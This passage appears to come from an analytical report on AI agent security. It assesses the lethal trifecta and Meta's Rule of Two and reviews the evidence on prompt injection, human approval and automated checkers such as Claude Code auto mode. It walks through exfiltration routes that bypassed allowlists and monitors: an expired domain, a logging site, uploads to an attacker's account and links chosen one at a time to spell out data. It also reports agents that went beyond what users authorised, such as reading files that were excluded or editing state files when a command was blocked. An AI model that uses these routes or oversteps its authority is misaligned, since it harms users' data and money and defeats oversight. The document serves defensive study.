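In June 2026, Neelou and colleagues applied the trifecta to finished products. Their AI Risk Quadrant scores 100 agents in ten classes, such as coding agents, browser agents and agents that talk to customers. Adversa AI, a security company with a commercial interest in the subject, led the work, and people from organizations such as Cisco and CrowdStrike contributed.

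The headline of SecurityWeek's *Security of 100 AI Agents Tested and Ranked* is misleading, because the team scored the agents from documents. According to Adversa AI, an automated series of AI programs collected public evidence and calculated the scores, and people reviewed flagged results and approved the final list. The scores describe each agent's default configuration and have three parts:

- attack surface, from 1 to 10: how easily an attacker can compromise the agent
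- blast radius, from 1 to 10: how much damage a compromised agent could do
- defense controls, from 0 to 15: how well its safeguards reduce the risk

An agent counts as well defended if it scores at least 7 out of 15 points, which is not a high bar. Of the 100 agents, 44 were well defended, 11 with a large attack surface and 33 with a small one. Another 40 had weak defenses and a large attack surface, and the remaining 16 had weak defenses and a small attack surface.

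Neelou and colleagues report that 98 of the 100 agents had the lethal trifecta. The exceptions were one general assistant and one data-engineering agent. They count anything the operator did not write as untrusted content, a broad definition that makes a high figure likely. They define the third condition as "outbound action" in one place and as the ability to "execute tools" in another, and the difference affects the classification. Their headline count implies that every conversational agent meets all three conditions, yet they attribute the low scores of "contained conversational bots" to a missing condition.

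The trifecta also distorts the attack-surface score. Any agent that meets all three conditions automatically scores at least 4.8, and a score below 5 counts as small. Since 49 of the 100 agents scored below 5 and only two of the 100 lack the trifecta, at least 47 of those 49 scored between 4.8 and 5. A buyer who chooses one of these 47 for its "small" attack surface may be relying on a difference of 0.2 points.

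In the report, tool execution alone explains 76% of the variance in blast-radius scores, though Adversa AI's summary attributes the same 76% to tool execution and sandboxing together. Either way, the relationship is partly built in, because the ability to run code makes up 20% of the score and several other components, such as file access, tend to accompany it. The scores also aren't based on measured damage from real attacks.

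Thirty-seven percent of the agents scored well on logging but poorly on the controls that prevent or limit harm. Logs help investigators after an incident, but 38% of the agents could finish an irreversible action before any monitoring could react.

The team also found that 83% of claimed defenses could not be publicly verified, though they may still exist. Neelou explained in Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* that verification meant evidence from public sources, not vendors' confidential documents. The scoring method gives fewer points to defenses that outsiders can't inspect, so the 44 well-defended agents may have scored well partly because of better documentation, and the group may be missing closed products with strong safeguards.

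### How much the flag reveals

A company choosing among these 100 agents would learn very little from the trifecta. Information theory measures this in bits. A flag that applies to exactly half of a group carries one bit per agent, the most a yes-or-no answer can carry. For a flag on 98 of 100 agents, the figure is:

- −0.98 × log₂(0.98) − 0.02 × log₂(0.02) ≈ 0.14 bits

The flag is even less useful for finding the well-defended agents. Only two agents lack the trifecta, so at least 42 of the 44 well-defended ones have it. Telling the well-defended agents from the rest takes about 0.99 bits of information per agent, and the flag provides at most 0.02 bits. This is partly by design, since the test records only whether a condition is present, not how well the vendor has protected it.

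Defenders of the trifecta can reply that a design rule doesn't have to rank products. The 98% figure may be accurate, because people want agents that read incoming material, know their affairs and act for them. If 98 of 100 houses had dangerous wiring, an inspection would also provide only 0.14 bits of information per house, but the owners would still need to know the result. The flag can also be very informative to a developer comparing two versions of the same agent, one that can send mail to anyone and one that can't send anything.

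This reply is convincing for designers but much less so for buyers and auditors. A company that rejected every flagged agent would have two products left, a general assistant and a data-engineering agent, and no coding agent. It will therefore approve some flagged agents, and it has to base those decisions on the controls around each agent and on evidence that the controls work.

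## What happens when one condition is removed

A designer who can't be sure that an agent will ignore hostile instructions can still take away something the attacker needs. This is the best argument for both the lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two. For an agent that holds private data and reads strangers' text, roughly:

- chance of theft = chance that an injected instruction takes effect × chance that it finds a way out

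Training and filters lower the first factor, but nobody can say by how much against a persistent attacker. Ordinary software can set the second factor to zero, in which case the first doesn't matter.

The argument depends on two premises. First, nobody can yet rely on models and filters to stop injections. If that became false, the rules would restrict agents heavily for little benefit. Second, designers can actually block every route by which data could leave. If they only think they have done so, the agent passes the test but the attack still works.

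### How well models resist injection

When Meta published its rule, the evidence for the first premise was already very strong. A joint team had just tested 12 published defenses in October 2025 and broken most of them with automated attacks. Willison reports that about 500 participants in an online contest with a $20,000 prize fund defeated all 12. The team's main conclusion was that testing a defense against a fixed set of sample attacks is almost useless, because real attackers adjust their attacks until one works.

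Models have improved since then. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Eighteen scenarios involved agents with tools for tasks such as shopping or finance, 15 involved programming agents, and 8 involved agents that operated a computer through its screen.

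Each participant controlled one piece of what the agent would read, such as an email or a code comment. To succeed, they had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and show no sign of the attack in its final answer. In one scenario, they had to get the agent to mark an email about a critical contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

Participants succeeded 8,648 times, in 3.2% of attempts. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are an uncertain guide to real attacks. Participants could read the conversation in advance and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But an attack that did its damage and left a trace in the answer usually counted as a failure.

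The number of successes also grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants were not running out of attacks that worked. At a constant success rate of 0.5%, an attacker would need about 139 independent attempts for an even chance of at least one success:

- 1 − 0.995^139 ≈ 0.50

Sending 139 emails costs almost nothing. Real attempts are not independent, because a bad idea tends to fail every time, and real attackers get less feedback than the contestants did. Still, the calculation shows why a low average is little comfort. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison discusses a suggestion in *The Economist* that builders of AI systems should work like Victorian engineers, who built in large margins because they couldn't trust their iron. Willison mostly accepts the comparison, but not for security, because attackers, unlike flaws in iron, will look for the few cases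 that get through.

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic could report an attack success rate of zero for Claude Code, its programming agent. The agent's "auto mode" replaces most requests for the user's approval with automatic checks. One check scans what tools return and warns the model about suspected injections. Another judges each tool call and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the results of a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. A successful attack would have caused serious harm, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud.

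| Agent | Mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | auto mode | 0% |
| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models | no permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | automatic review | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | full access | 19.03% |

Anthropic's models resisted nearly every attack even without auto mode, so the absence of successful attacks with it on is little evidence of how well the checks work. Many more attacks succeeded against OpenAI's models without the automatic reviewer, and adding it cut successes by more than two thirds.

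A result of zero in 720 attempts does not imply a true rate of zero. Ten runs of one scenario are not ten independent tests, so 72 is the safer sample size. If 4% of all such scenarios would work, a random sample of 72 would still contain no working one about 5% of the time:

- 0.96^72 ≈ 0.05

Trajectory Labs had optimized the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than the models in the table. Both agents used the same generic browser tools, without the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published. Anthropic says that auto mode "does not eliminate risk".

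Less than three weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi (2026), described an attack on this exact configuration in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. Starting with an ordinary request to summarize a website, he got Claude Code, running Opus 5 in auto mode, to execute an attacker's code in 60 to 80% of attempts. The sample was small, but an attacker needs only one working method. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, Anthropic told Rehberger that the behavior was working as designed.

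In *27th August 2026*, Willison (2026) accepted a reader's point that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed a malicious instruction from the site. The attacker had prepared the environment so that the agent's own reasonable-looking steps did the damage. This strengthens the case for blocking the path, since a filter for hostile instructions would have found none. In a few runs, the agent noticed the compromise and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the cleanup. Rehberger and Willison both recommend running such agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and no passwords or keys within reach. The attacker's code might still run there, but it would have little to steal and few ways to send it out.

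Newer models are still vulnerable to prompt injection. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figures for that model, which are 99.99% robustness against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. If the second figure is a rate per attempt, about one indirect attack in 35 succeeds. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, is built on office tasks such as analyzing a bond portfolio and includes successful attacks on leading models from every provider.

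Some attacks may be impossible to filter out. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) consider an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The wording is not suspicious. The agent should act only if the approval is real, but it may have no way to find out. They argue informally that every fixed policy has a drawback here, because accepting such claims lets attackers use false ones, while rejecting them also blocks honest requests.

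Their experiments support the practical part of this argument. They tested two injection classifiers on 8,400 emails in matched pairs. The emails in each pair differed by only one clause, which in one of them claimed an authority the user had not granted. The classifiers scored between 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is unsurprising because such classifiers detect the vocabulary of known attacks, and none of these emails contained it. More worrying, an automated attacker that kept adjusting its claims about the context succeeded against an email assistant 96.7% of the time. Fixed attacks had succeeded against the same assistant less than 1% of the time.

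The dilemma disappears if the agent can check a claim against a record the sender can't change, such as a company's own log of approvals. Many everyday claims have no such record. For those claims, removing a condition doesn't resolve the dilemma, because the agent has to refuse some honest requests to be certain of refusing the dishonest ones.

The first premise is therefore weaker than it was in 2025, but it still holds. A resistant model may protect well against a message that a criminal sends unchanged to a million inboxes, but Rehberger's result suggests that it is poor protection for anyone an expert would spend a few days attacking.

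### Why designers usually close the way out

Both rules let the designer choose which condition to remove. Willison considers the outgoing channel by far the easiest to restrict without making the system much less useful. Email-Bot, for example, kept most of its value when its sending was restricted. An assistant that can't contact arbitrary websites can still search, summarize and draft. Software can enforce the restriction by checking each web address against a list.

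OpenAI's Lockdown Mode removes this condition in ChatGPT. The company described the setting in February 2026 and began offering it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that the setting "deterministically disables" tools that an attacker could use to get data out. ChatGPT can browse only cached copies of pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*, adds that ChatGPT can't retrieve images from the web, download files for analysis, or use deep research or agent mode, and that it may not display images in ordinary answers. Willison likes the design because it doesn't depend on another AI system, which an attacker could also trick.

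Lockdown Mode turns off much of what makes ChatGPT an agent, and OpenAI recommends it only for people and organizations that handle sensitive data. Willison infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect everyone else from a determined attacker.

Data can still leave in some ways with Lockdown Mode on. In company-managed workspaces, connected apps keep working unless an administrator disables them, and OpenAI advises against letting an app write anything an outsider could see. Users can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, and it doesn't affect Codex's network access. It also doesn't change how ChatGPT's memory works, so an injected instruction saved to memory during a locked chat could in principle take effect in a later, unlocked one.

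Claude's fetch tool has a narrower restriction that still allows live browsing. According to *15th July 2026* (Willison, 2026), the tool opens only exact addresses that the user entered or that Claude's search tool returned, so it blocks any address to which the agent has attached private details. Meta proposed much the same control for its travel assistant.

Restrictions like these take upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability. Before auto mode, users who were tired of approving every step had one other option, a setting that let the agent do anything without asking. Anthropic considers that setting unsafe in most situations, but some people will turn to it if a restriction takes too much work.

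### Five ways out that stayed open

Designers can easily overlook an outgoing channel. In September 2025, a researcher showed that the search tool in Notion's new agent accepted web addresses as well as search terms, so the tool could also send data out. Notion had left that channel open, but researchers also got data out of five other products whose designers had limited where it could go.

Salesforce's agent product, Agentforce, displayed answers on a page with a content security policy, a list of the sites from which a browser may load images. One domain on the list had expired, and researchers at Noma Security registered it. The agent's answers could then load an image from that domain, with details of sales leads attached to the request. Salesforce corrected the list and added a mechanism that stops the agent from generating links to untrusted domains. The policy had become unsafe without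 anyone editing it, so a reviewer who checked it while Salesforce still owned the domain would have been right to approve it.

Google's Antigravity, a programming editor with a built-in agent, also limited the agent's browser to approved domains. The default list included a public logging site where anyone can create an address and read the requests that arrive there. PromptArmor showed in November 2025 that an attacker could use that site to collect a user's secret keys. Antigravity should have kept the agent from reading the keys because it refused to open files that a project excludes from its shared code, but the agent read the file through the command line. Google had already listed data theft through the browser agent as a known issue that it was working to fix.

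Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, allowed web traffic only to a list of domains that included Anthropic's own. *14th January 2026* (Willison, 2026) describes how PromptArmor got past this restriction. Anthropic's servers store files for many customers, so an attacker could get the agent to upload the user's files to the attacker's account there. The approved domain was trustworthy, but the list didn't restrict who could receive the files. Rehberger had reported the same gap in an earlier Claude feature in 2025. *Claude Pirate* (wunderwuzzi) suggested closing it by letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Willison's post on Cowork doesn't mention a fix.

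Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* describes a later chain of flaws in Claude.ai, again including one at Anthropic's own addresses, a page on claude.com that could forward visitors to any site. CPO Magazine reported that Anthropic had fixed the injection flaw but was still working on the forwarding page and on a flaw in the Claude API, the interface through which other programs use Claude.

Claude's fetch tool failed for a subtler reason. Besides addresses from the user and from search results, it could open links on pages it had already fetched. This looked safe because Claude couldn't alter those links. But the owner of a site can see which link a visitor chooses, and a choice among 26 links conveys up to

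- log₂(26) ≈ 4.7 bits

which is enough for one letter of the alphabet. Ayush Paul used this gap to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Willison reports that Anthropic paid no bounty, saying it had already found the problem internally, and has since stopped the tool from following links on pages it fetches.

In Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, data could leak after the agent had finished its work. The agent could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval, which hardly looks like external communication. But when the user opened one, the program displaying it could leak data by loading images from outside websites. Researchers showed that this data could include download links that worked without a login, giving an attacker whole files. Willison mentions no fix in his May 2026 note on the attack.

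These five cases can't show how often designers fail, because researchers rarely write about restrictions that hold. The restrictions still had some value, and Claude's rule about addresses stopped the simplest form of the attack. They are also easier to repair than a model. Once Anthropic had removed the ability to follow links, no rewording of the attack could restore it, whereas a model that refuses one malicious message may accept the next. But before the researchers published, a reviewer could reasonably have recorded the outgoing channel as closed in any of these products. The agent would then have passed the trifecta test and given its owner false assurance.

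### When a condition is really gone

A reviewer should assume that an attacker chooses everything the model writes, including every tool call. The agent has no way to leak private data only if outsiders still couldn't learn anything about it. David C's advice to assume that an attacker controls the agent's tools suggests this test, which is stricter than checking whether the agent has a tool for sending things.

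Claude's fetch tool failed this test as long as it followed links, because an attacker who picked the links could spell out a name. Copilot Cowork failed it because an attacker who wrote the message could include an image. Browsing in Lockdown Mode passes if requests never leave OpenAI's network, but a connected app fails if it posts where outsiders can read.

Applying the test requires following the data past the agent to the program where someone opens it. It also requires checking who can read data sent to an approved address. Anthropic's servers, for example, were a safe destination for one customer's files only if the files went to that customer's own account. Someone has to repeat the test because the answer can change when a domain expires or an administrator connects an app.

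The other two conditions have to be judged just as strictly. Private data is out of reach only if none of the agent's tools can read it. Antigravity's agent, for example, got around a ban on certain files by using a different tool. Untrusted content is removed only if no attacker's text can enter the agent's context, including through its memory.

An agent that passes such a test is better protected against theft than one that relies on injection resistance, however high its score, because theft fails even when the injection succeeds. If the designer has only restricted the ways the agent can send data out, the owner still depends on the model to refuse, and an attacker can keep trying. Even blocking all of them prevents only theft. In the competition, the agent that hid the email about the contract deadline didn't need to send anything out.

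## Human approval as the permitted exception

Meta's Rule of Two lets an agent have all three properties in one session if a person, or "another reliable means of validation", supervises it. Most useful agents need this exception. In the AI Risk Quadrant, 98 of 100 agents had the trifecta, and therefore all three of Meta's properties. Even if the survey's broad definitions doubled the count, about half of the agents would comply with the rule only if supervised.

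Meta's two-property designs also rely on people, who check Email-Bot's drafts and confirm the travel assistant's bookings. Meta prefers to satisfy the rule with human approval and ordinary software restrictions. It concedes that the rule will fit some agents badly, such as a background process for which asking a person is "disruptive or ineffective". The rule sets no standard for how carefully the person must review the agent's actions, so an owner who approves everything without reading it still counts as a supervisor.

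### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic published a controlled test of human approval in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never actually ran.

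The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Auto mode, Claude Code's automated checker, blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, but testers blocked only 6 of the 116 that auto mode missed. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than auto mode alone. Two layers of approval can therefore add less protection than their separate scores suggest.

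Some attacks need several approvals. Suppose an attack has three dangerous steps, and each independently passes a person with probability 0.864, the testers' average:

- 0.864³ ≈ 0.64

The person has three chances to stop the attack, and it still succeeds about 64% of the time. That estimate generously assumes the three decisions are independent, but someone who has stopped reading will probably approve all three steps. If the same people always approved everything, the attack would succeed 86% of the time.

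The study has several limits. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer with a live database. But knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The inserted command probably had little to do with the tester's task, which would make it easy to catch for a checker that compares actions with the user's request. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, in an announcement that made auto mode the default. Willison accepted that constant confirmation doesn't produce safe behavior, but noted that auto mode missed 11% of the commands and asked for more independent evidence on prompt injection.

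### What users do with their own prompts

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them, and the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves 99.1% of the actions it examines.

The steps people take to avoid prompts are better evidence. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and that 62% of users have at some point bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written rules that exempt some shell commands from approval. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python program, which in practice lets it do nearly anything.

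OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) mentions a settings file that always allowed a command for starting Codex without restrictions. Inexperience doesn't explain such choices, since new users fully auto-approve about 20% of sessions and experienced users grant more autonomy, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A reviewer may therefore record that a person approves every command when the user has switched the prompts off.

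Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested it. Harm that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, and that the user had not explicitly requested, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

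These results from real work support the tester study, but they are weaker evidence of cause and effect because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier tasks. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, that mode's percentage would fall without any gain in safety.

### When people look more closely

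Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of single actions. Claude presents plans less often, at natural pauses, and they describe the work in terms the user cares about. The higher rejection rate shows that people pay attention to plans, but not that they detect danger, because a user may reject a plan that would produce the wrong program. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirmation at intermediate points shortened tasks by 13.54% in an experiment with 48 people, and 81% of participants preferred it. These results support asking at natural pauses, but they measure convenience rather than whether users detect danger.

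An approval prompt for a single action often lacks the information the user needs to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 reports of file damage by agents partly to user review. In 80 of those 105, the action was auto-approved, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine whatever the script contains.

An action that is harmless in itself can also complete a harmful sequence. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injected instruction makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into a report, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, so the reviewer can spot the violation only by connecting the file's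 contents with the original instruction.

They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and divided them among four versions of the approval screen.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact inputs to the tool | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Inputs, user's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
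| Same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Stating the consequence added an estimated 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the data are also compatible with no gain. When a violation depended on links across several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either of the last two screens.

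Even with the worst screen, these volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe requests, over three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. But they had only 12 decisions to make, reviewing was their only task, and half the requests were unsafe. In ordinary use, unsafe requests are rare and arrive while the user is trying to finish something else. Reviewing 100 prompts carefully, at 33 seconds each, would also take 55 minutes.

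Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, argues that people who must approve every irreversible action end up approving without checking, and proposes asking them less often, only about what nobody has verified in advance. Metere offers no data for this, and an experiment by Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, suggests that asking less often may not be enough.

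Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of its 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the assigned tasks. One group had to allow or deny every action. A second group saw only the actions that a model referred to them, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence. The first two groups blocked 59.6% and 53.9% of the unrequested actions. The third group averaged 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for the first, but blocked only about 40%.

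Most of the rules (114 of 140) were "ask" rules, which left the decision to the user. People then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw, and 133 of the 148 that went ahead had a person's approval. Some approvals were reasonable, since few people would mind an assistant calling the airport to confirm a flight. Participants reported high control under all three designs. Those who had written their own rules felt as much in control as people who had blocked considerably more, although the rules gave them less protection.

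The model in the second group had referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, and people approved 46% of them. A checker can therefore lose much of its benefit if it detects a problem and then asks a person to decide. Auto mode usually blocks the action and lets Claude look for another approach, but it returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

Approving an agent's finished work is no easier. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do ordinary tasks with an agent that an attacker had compromised, such as picking the best job candidate when one CV contained hidden instructions. With only a disclaimer at the start, 8.6% noticed anything odd. An alert that interrupted them at suspicious output raised this to only 25.0%, and it requires software that can already recognize such output. Technical professionals did no better than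 other users.

### Automated checkers as the other means of validation

Meta doesn't define what makes other means of validation "reliable". In October 2025, it still described having one AI system approve another's actions as a research goal. Vendors have since made this normal practice. OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the default on every Claude Code plan. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of permission systems, finds that commercial agents tend to offer such AI checks as the only alternative to constant permission requests.

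In auto mode, a separate model checks shell commands, web requests and most other actions, but not read-only tool calls or edits to files inside the project. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the tools' output so that neither the agent nor an attacker can use them to get an action approved. A fast first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders the flagged actions.

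The second stage makes the checker tolerable to use but also lets more dangerous actions through. On 10,000 real actions, it cut the share wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves each action by hand, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

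OpenAI's reviewer examines only actions that would leave Codex's sandbox. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. In tests on synthetic cases, it caught 90.3% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted and 99.3% of actions that came from injections aimed at running code or stealing data. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer is not "a guarantee of security", because people and automated attackers had misled it into approving commands.

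Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It showed Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened auto mode's checker, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new checker caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

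Over all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That total includes the attacks Anthropic had studied, which could flatter the result. But if the unseen attacks also started at 12%, their new rate would be:

- 0.12 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.02 ≈ 0.08

The improvement therefore seems to extend to new attacks of the same general kind.

### Why the miss rates range from 6 to 81%

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) reported a far worse result than any of Anthropic's. They wrote 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance: deleting old branches (parallel versions of a project's code), canceling jobs, restarting services and clearing out old files. Each request made the user's aim clear but left open which items to act on, how many, or how risky the action was. Auto mode failed to stop 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority.

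| Dangerous actions in the test | Missed by auto mode |
|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Apollo's synthetic attacks, after the improvements | 7% |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| 52 real actions beyond the user's wishes | 17% |
| Ambiguous requests, only actions the checker examined | 70.3% |
| Ambiguous requests, all actions | 81.0% |

Part of the difference comes from actions the checker never examined. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode blocked 27 unauthorized actions and missed 115. These counts and the published rates imply that 51 of the misses were file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without a check. When the usual command for a task was unavailable, agents often achieved the same effect by editing the files that recorded its state.

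The other 64 misses were actions the checker examined and allowed. Unlike sending passwords to a stranger, which is wrong under almost any request, deleting a branch is wrong only if the user meant a different one. Anthropic had found the same weakness in its own tests, where in most of the misses it examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, a request to "clean up" some code doesn't authorize overwriting its history.

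The way the cases were selected also affects the results. Anthropic's 52 real cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the set excludes overreach that nobody noticed. Ji and colleagues deliberately wrote borderline cases, and they tested the system by early April, before it was improved. Making the checker stricter would not have solved the problem, because the checker already blocked 31.9% of the legitimate actions it examined.

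None of these figures is a general miss rate. The Rule of Two is mainly about prompt injection, so the low figures are more relevant to it. So is the result that all 720 injection attempts against auto mode failed, but unlike Rehberger's successful attack, those attempts were not adapted to the current system. The higher figures better indicate the risk from an agent that misunderstands its owner.

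### Judging a command by its effects

Automated checkers can miss harm for reasons other than ambiguity. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shall We Approve?* that the same command can do different things on different computers. The command "make clean" runs whatever a project's build file defines as cleaning, which may delete temporary files in one project and the source code and its whole history in another. A checker that reads only the command cannot tell these cases apart.

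Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a tool the user asked the agent to run secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Harm occurred in 71.6% of the tasks with no approval step and in 62.7% with auto mode. They ran auto mode with another company's models as both agent and checker, so its usual models might do better. But even a stronger model would lack information about code it hadn't seen.

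Their own system, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox without network access, records what changes, and shows a short report to an AI approver. If the approver objects, Caper restores the earlier state. Replacing auto mode's checker with Caper, with everything else unchanged, reduced harm from 62.7% to 6.9%. In its standard form, Caper blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks with harmless tools. Without the report, the same approver blocked 61.8% of them, so being strict did not make up for not seeing a command's effects.

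The tests included no attacker who tried to defeat Caper, for example with a program that recognizes the sandbox and delays its harmful actions. Caper handles only shell commands and can undo only what happens inside the sandbox. It can restore a deleted file, but restoring a computer's earlier state can't recall an email or a payment, so the approver must judge those before they happen.

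## Attacks that change or destroy things without stealing data

An agent that pays money to an attacker has caused a loss even if it reveals nothing. The lethal trifecta doesn't describe this kind of harm because Willison framed it around an attacker who steals data. Someone who only wants to change or destroy something needs the agent to read untrusted content and to be capable of a consequential action, meaning a tool call whose effect matters outside the conversation, such as a payment or a deletion:

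- theft = untrusted content AND private data AND external communication
- harmful change = untrusted content AND consequential action

A test that flags an agent only when all three trifecta conditions are present can pass an agent that is open to attacks that change or destroy things without stealing data. Untrusted content is the only condition that these attacks share with data theft, so it is the only one whose removal stops both. Designers usually prefer to close the outgoing channel, which prevents theft but leaves the agent free to delete files. Closing the channel prevents a harmful change only when the agent would make that change through the channel itself, as when Email-Bot loses its ability to send mail.

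### An insurance claim that pays itself

Blue41, a company that sells monitoring for agents, illustrates the gap with an insurer's agent that reads claim documents and can approve and pay claims. An attacker files a claim and uses hidden text in it to state that the claim is verified and tell the agent to pay €4,800 into a given account. The agent reads the document as part of its normal work and calls the payout tool with the attacker's amount and account number, so the insurer loses the money without any data leaking.

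Blue41 concludes that the trifecta was not present, but that depends on what the agent can do. If it can open other customers' claims, it has access to private data. If it can also write the reference line on a bank transfer, the attacker could receive some of that data along with the money. A strict reviewer would therefore flag many real claims agents. Suppose the insurer then limits the agent to one claim at a time and has ordinary software fill in the reference line. The agent now passes the trifecta test, yet the fraudulent payout still works. The insurer has prevented data theft, but it has false assurance if it takes the pass to mean that the agent is safe to handle money.

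Blue41's second example is an attack on availability. The agent looks up claims through a service that charges for each query. An attacker hides text instructing the agent to look up every previous claim, one at a time, and to retry whenever a lookup fails. The bill rises until the service restricts the insurer's account, which also blocks lookups for honest claimants. At an assumed €0.10 per lookup, looking up 100,000 old claims would cost €10,000 before retries.

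This attack can get past Meta's rule as well. Suppose the agent can only look claims up and has no payout tool. If the lookup service is inside the company, the agent reads untrusted documents [A] and private records [B] but neither changes state nor communicates externally, so the rule allows it to run unsupervised. Yet Meta lists "system disruption" among the outcomes it wants to minimize. A spending limit for each claim would stop the attack, but neither rule covers spending limits.

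### Willison's correction and Meta's reply

In November 2025, Willison wrote that Meta's Rule of Two "neatly solves" the trifecta's narrowness by adding state change to the third condition. He later updated the web version of the post to object to the "safe" label on [AC] agents, and noted that an exception for this pair would undermine the rule's simplicity. The newsletter copy has the praise but not the correction, so a subscriber who read only that version could still believe the problem was solved.

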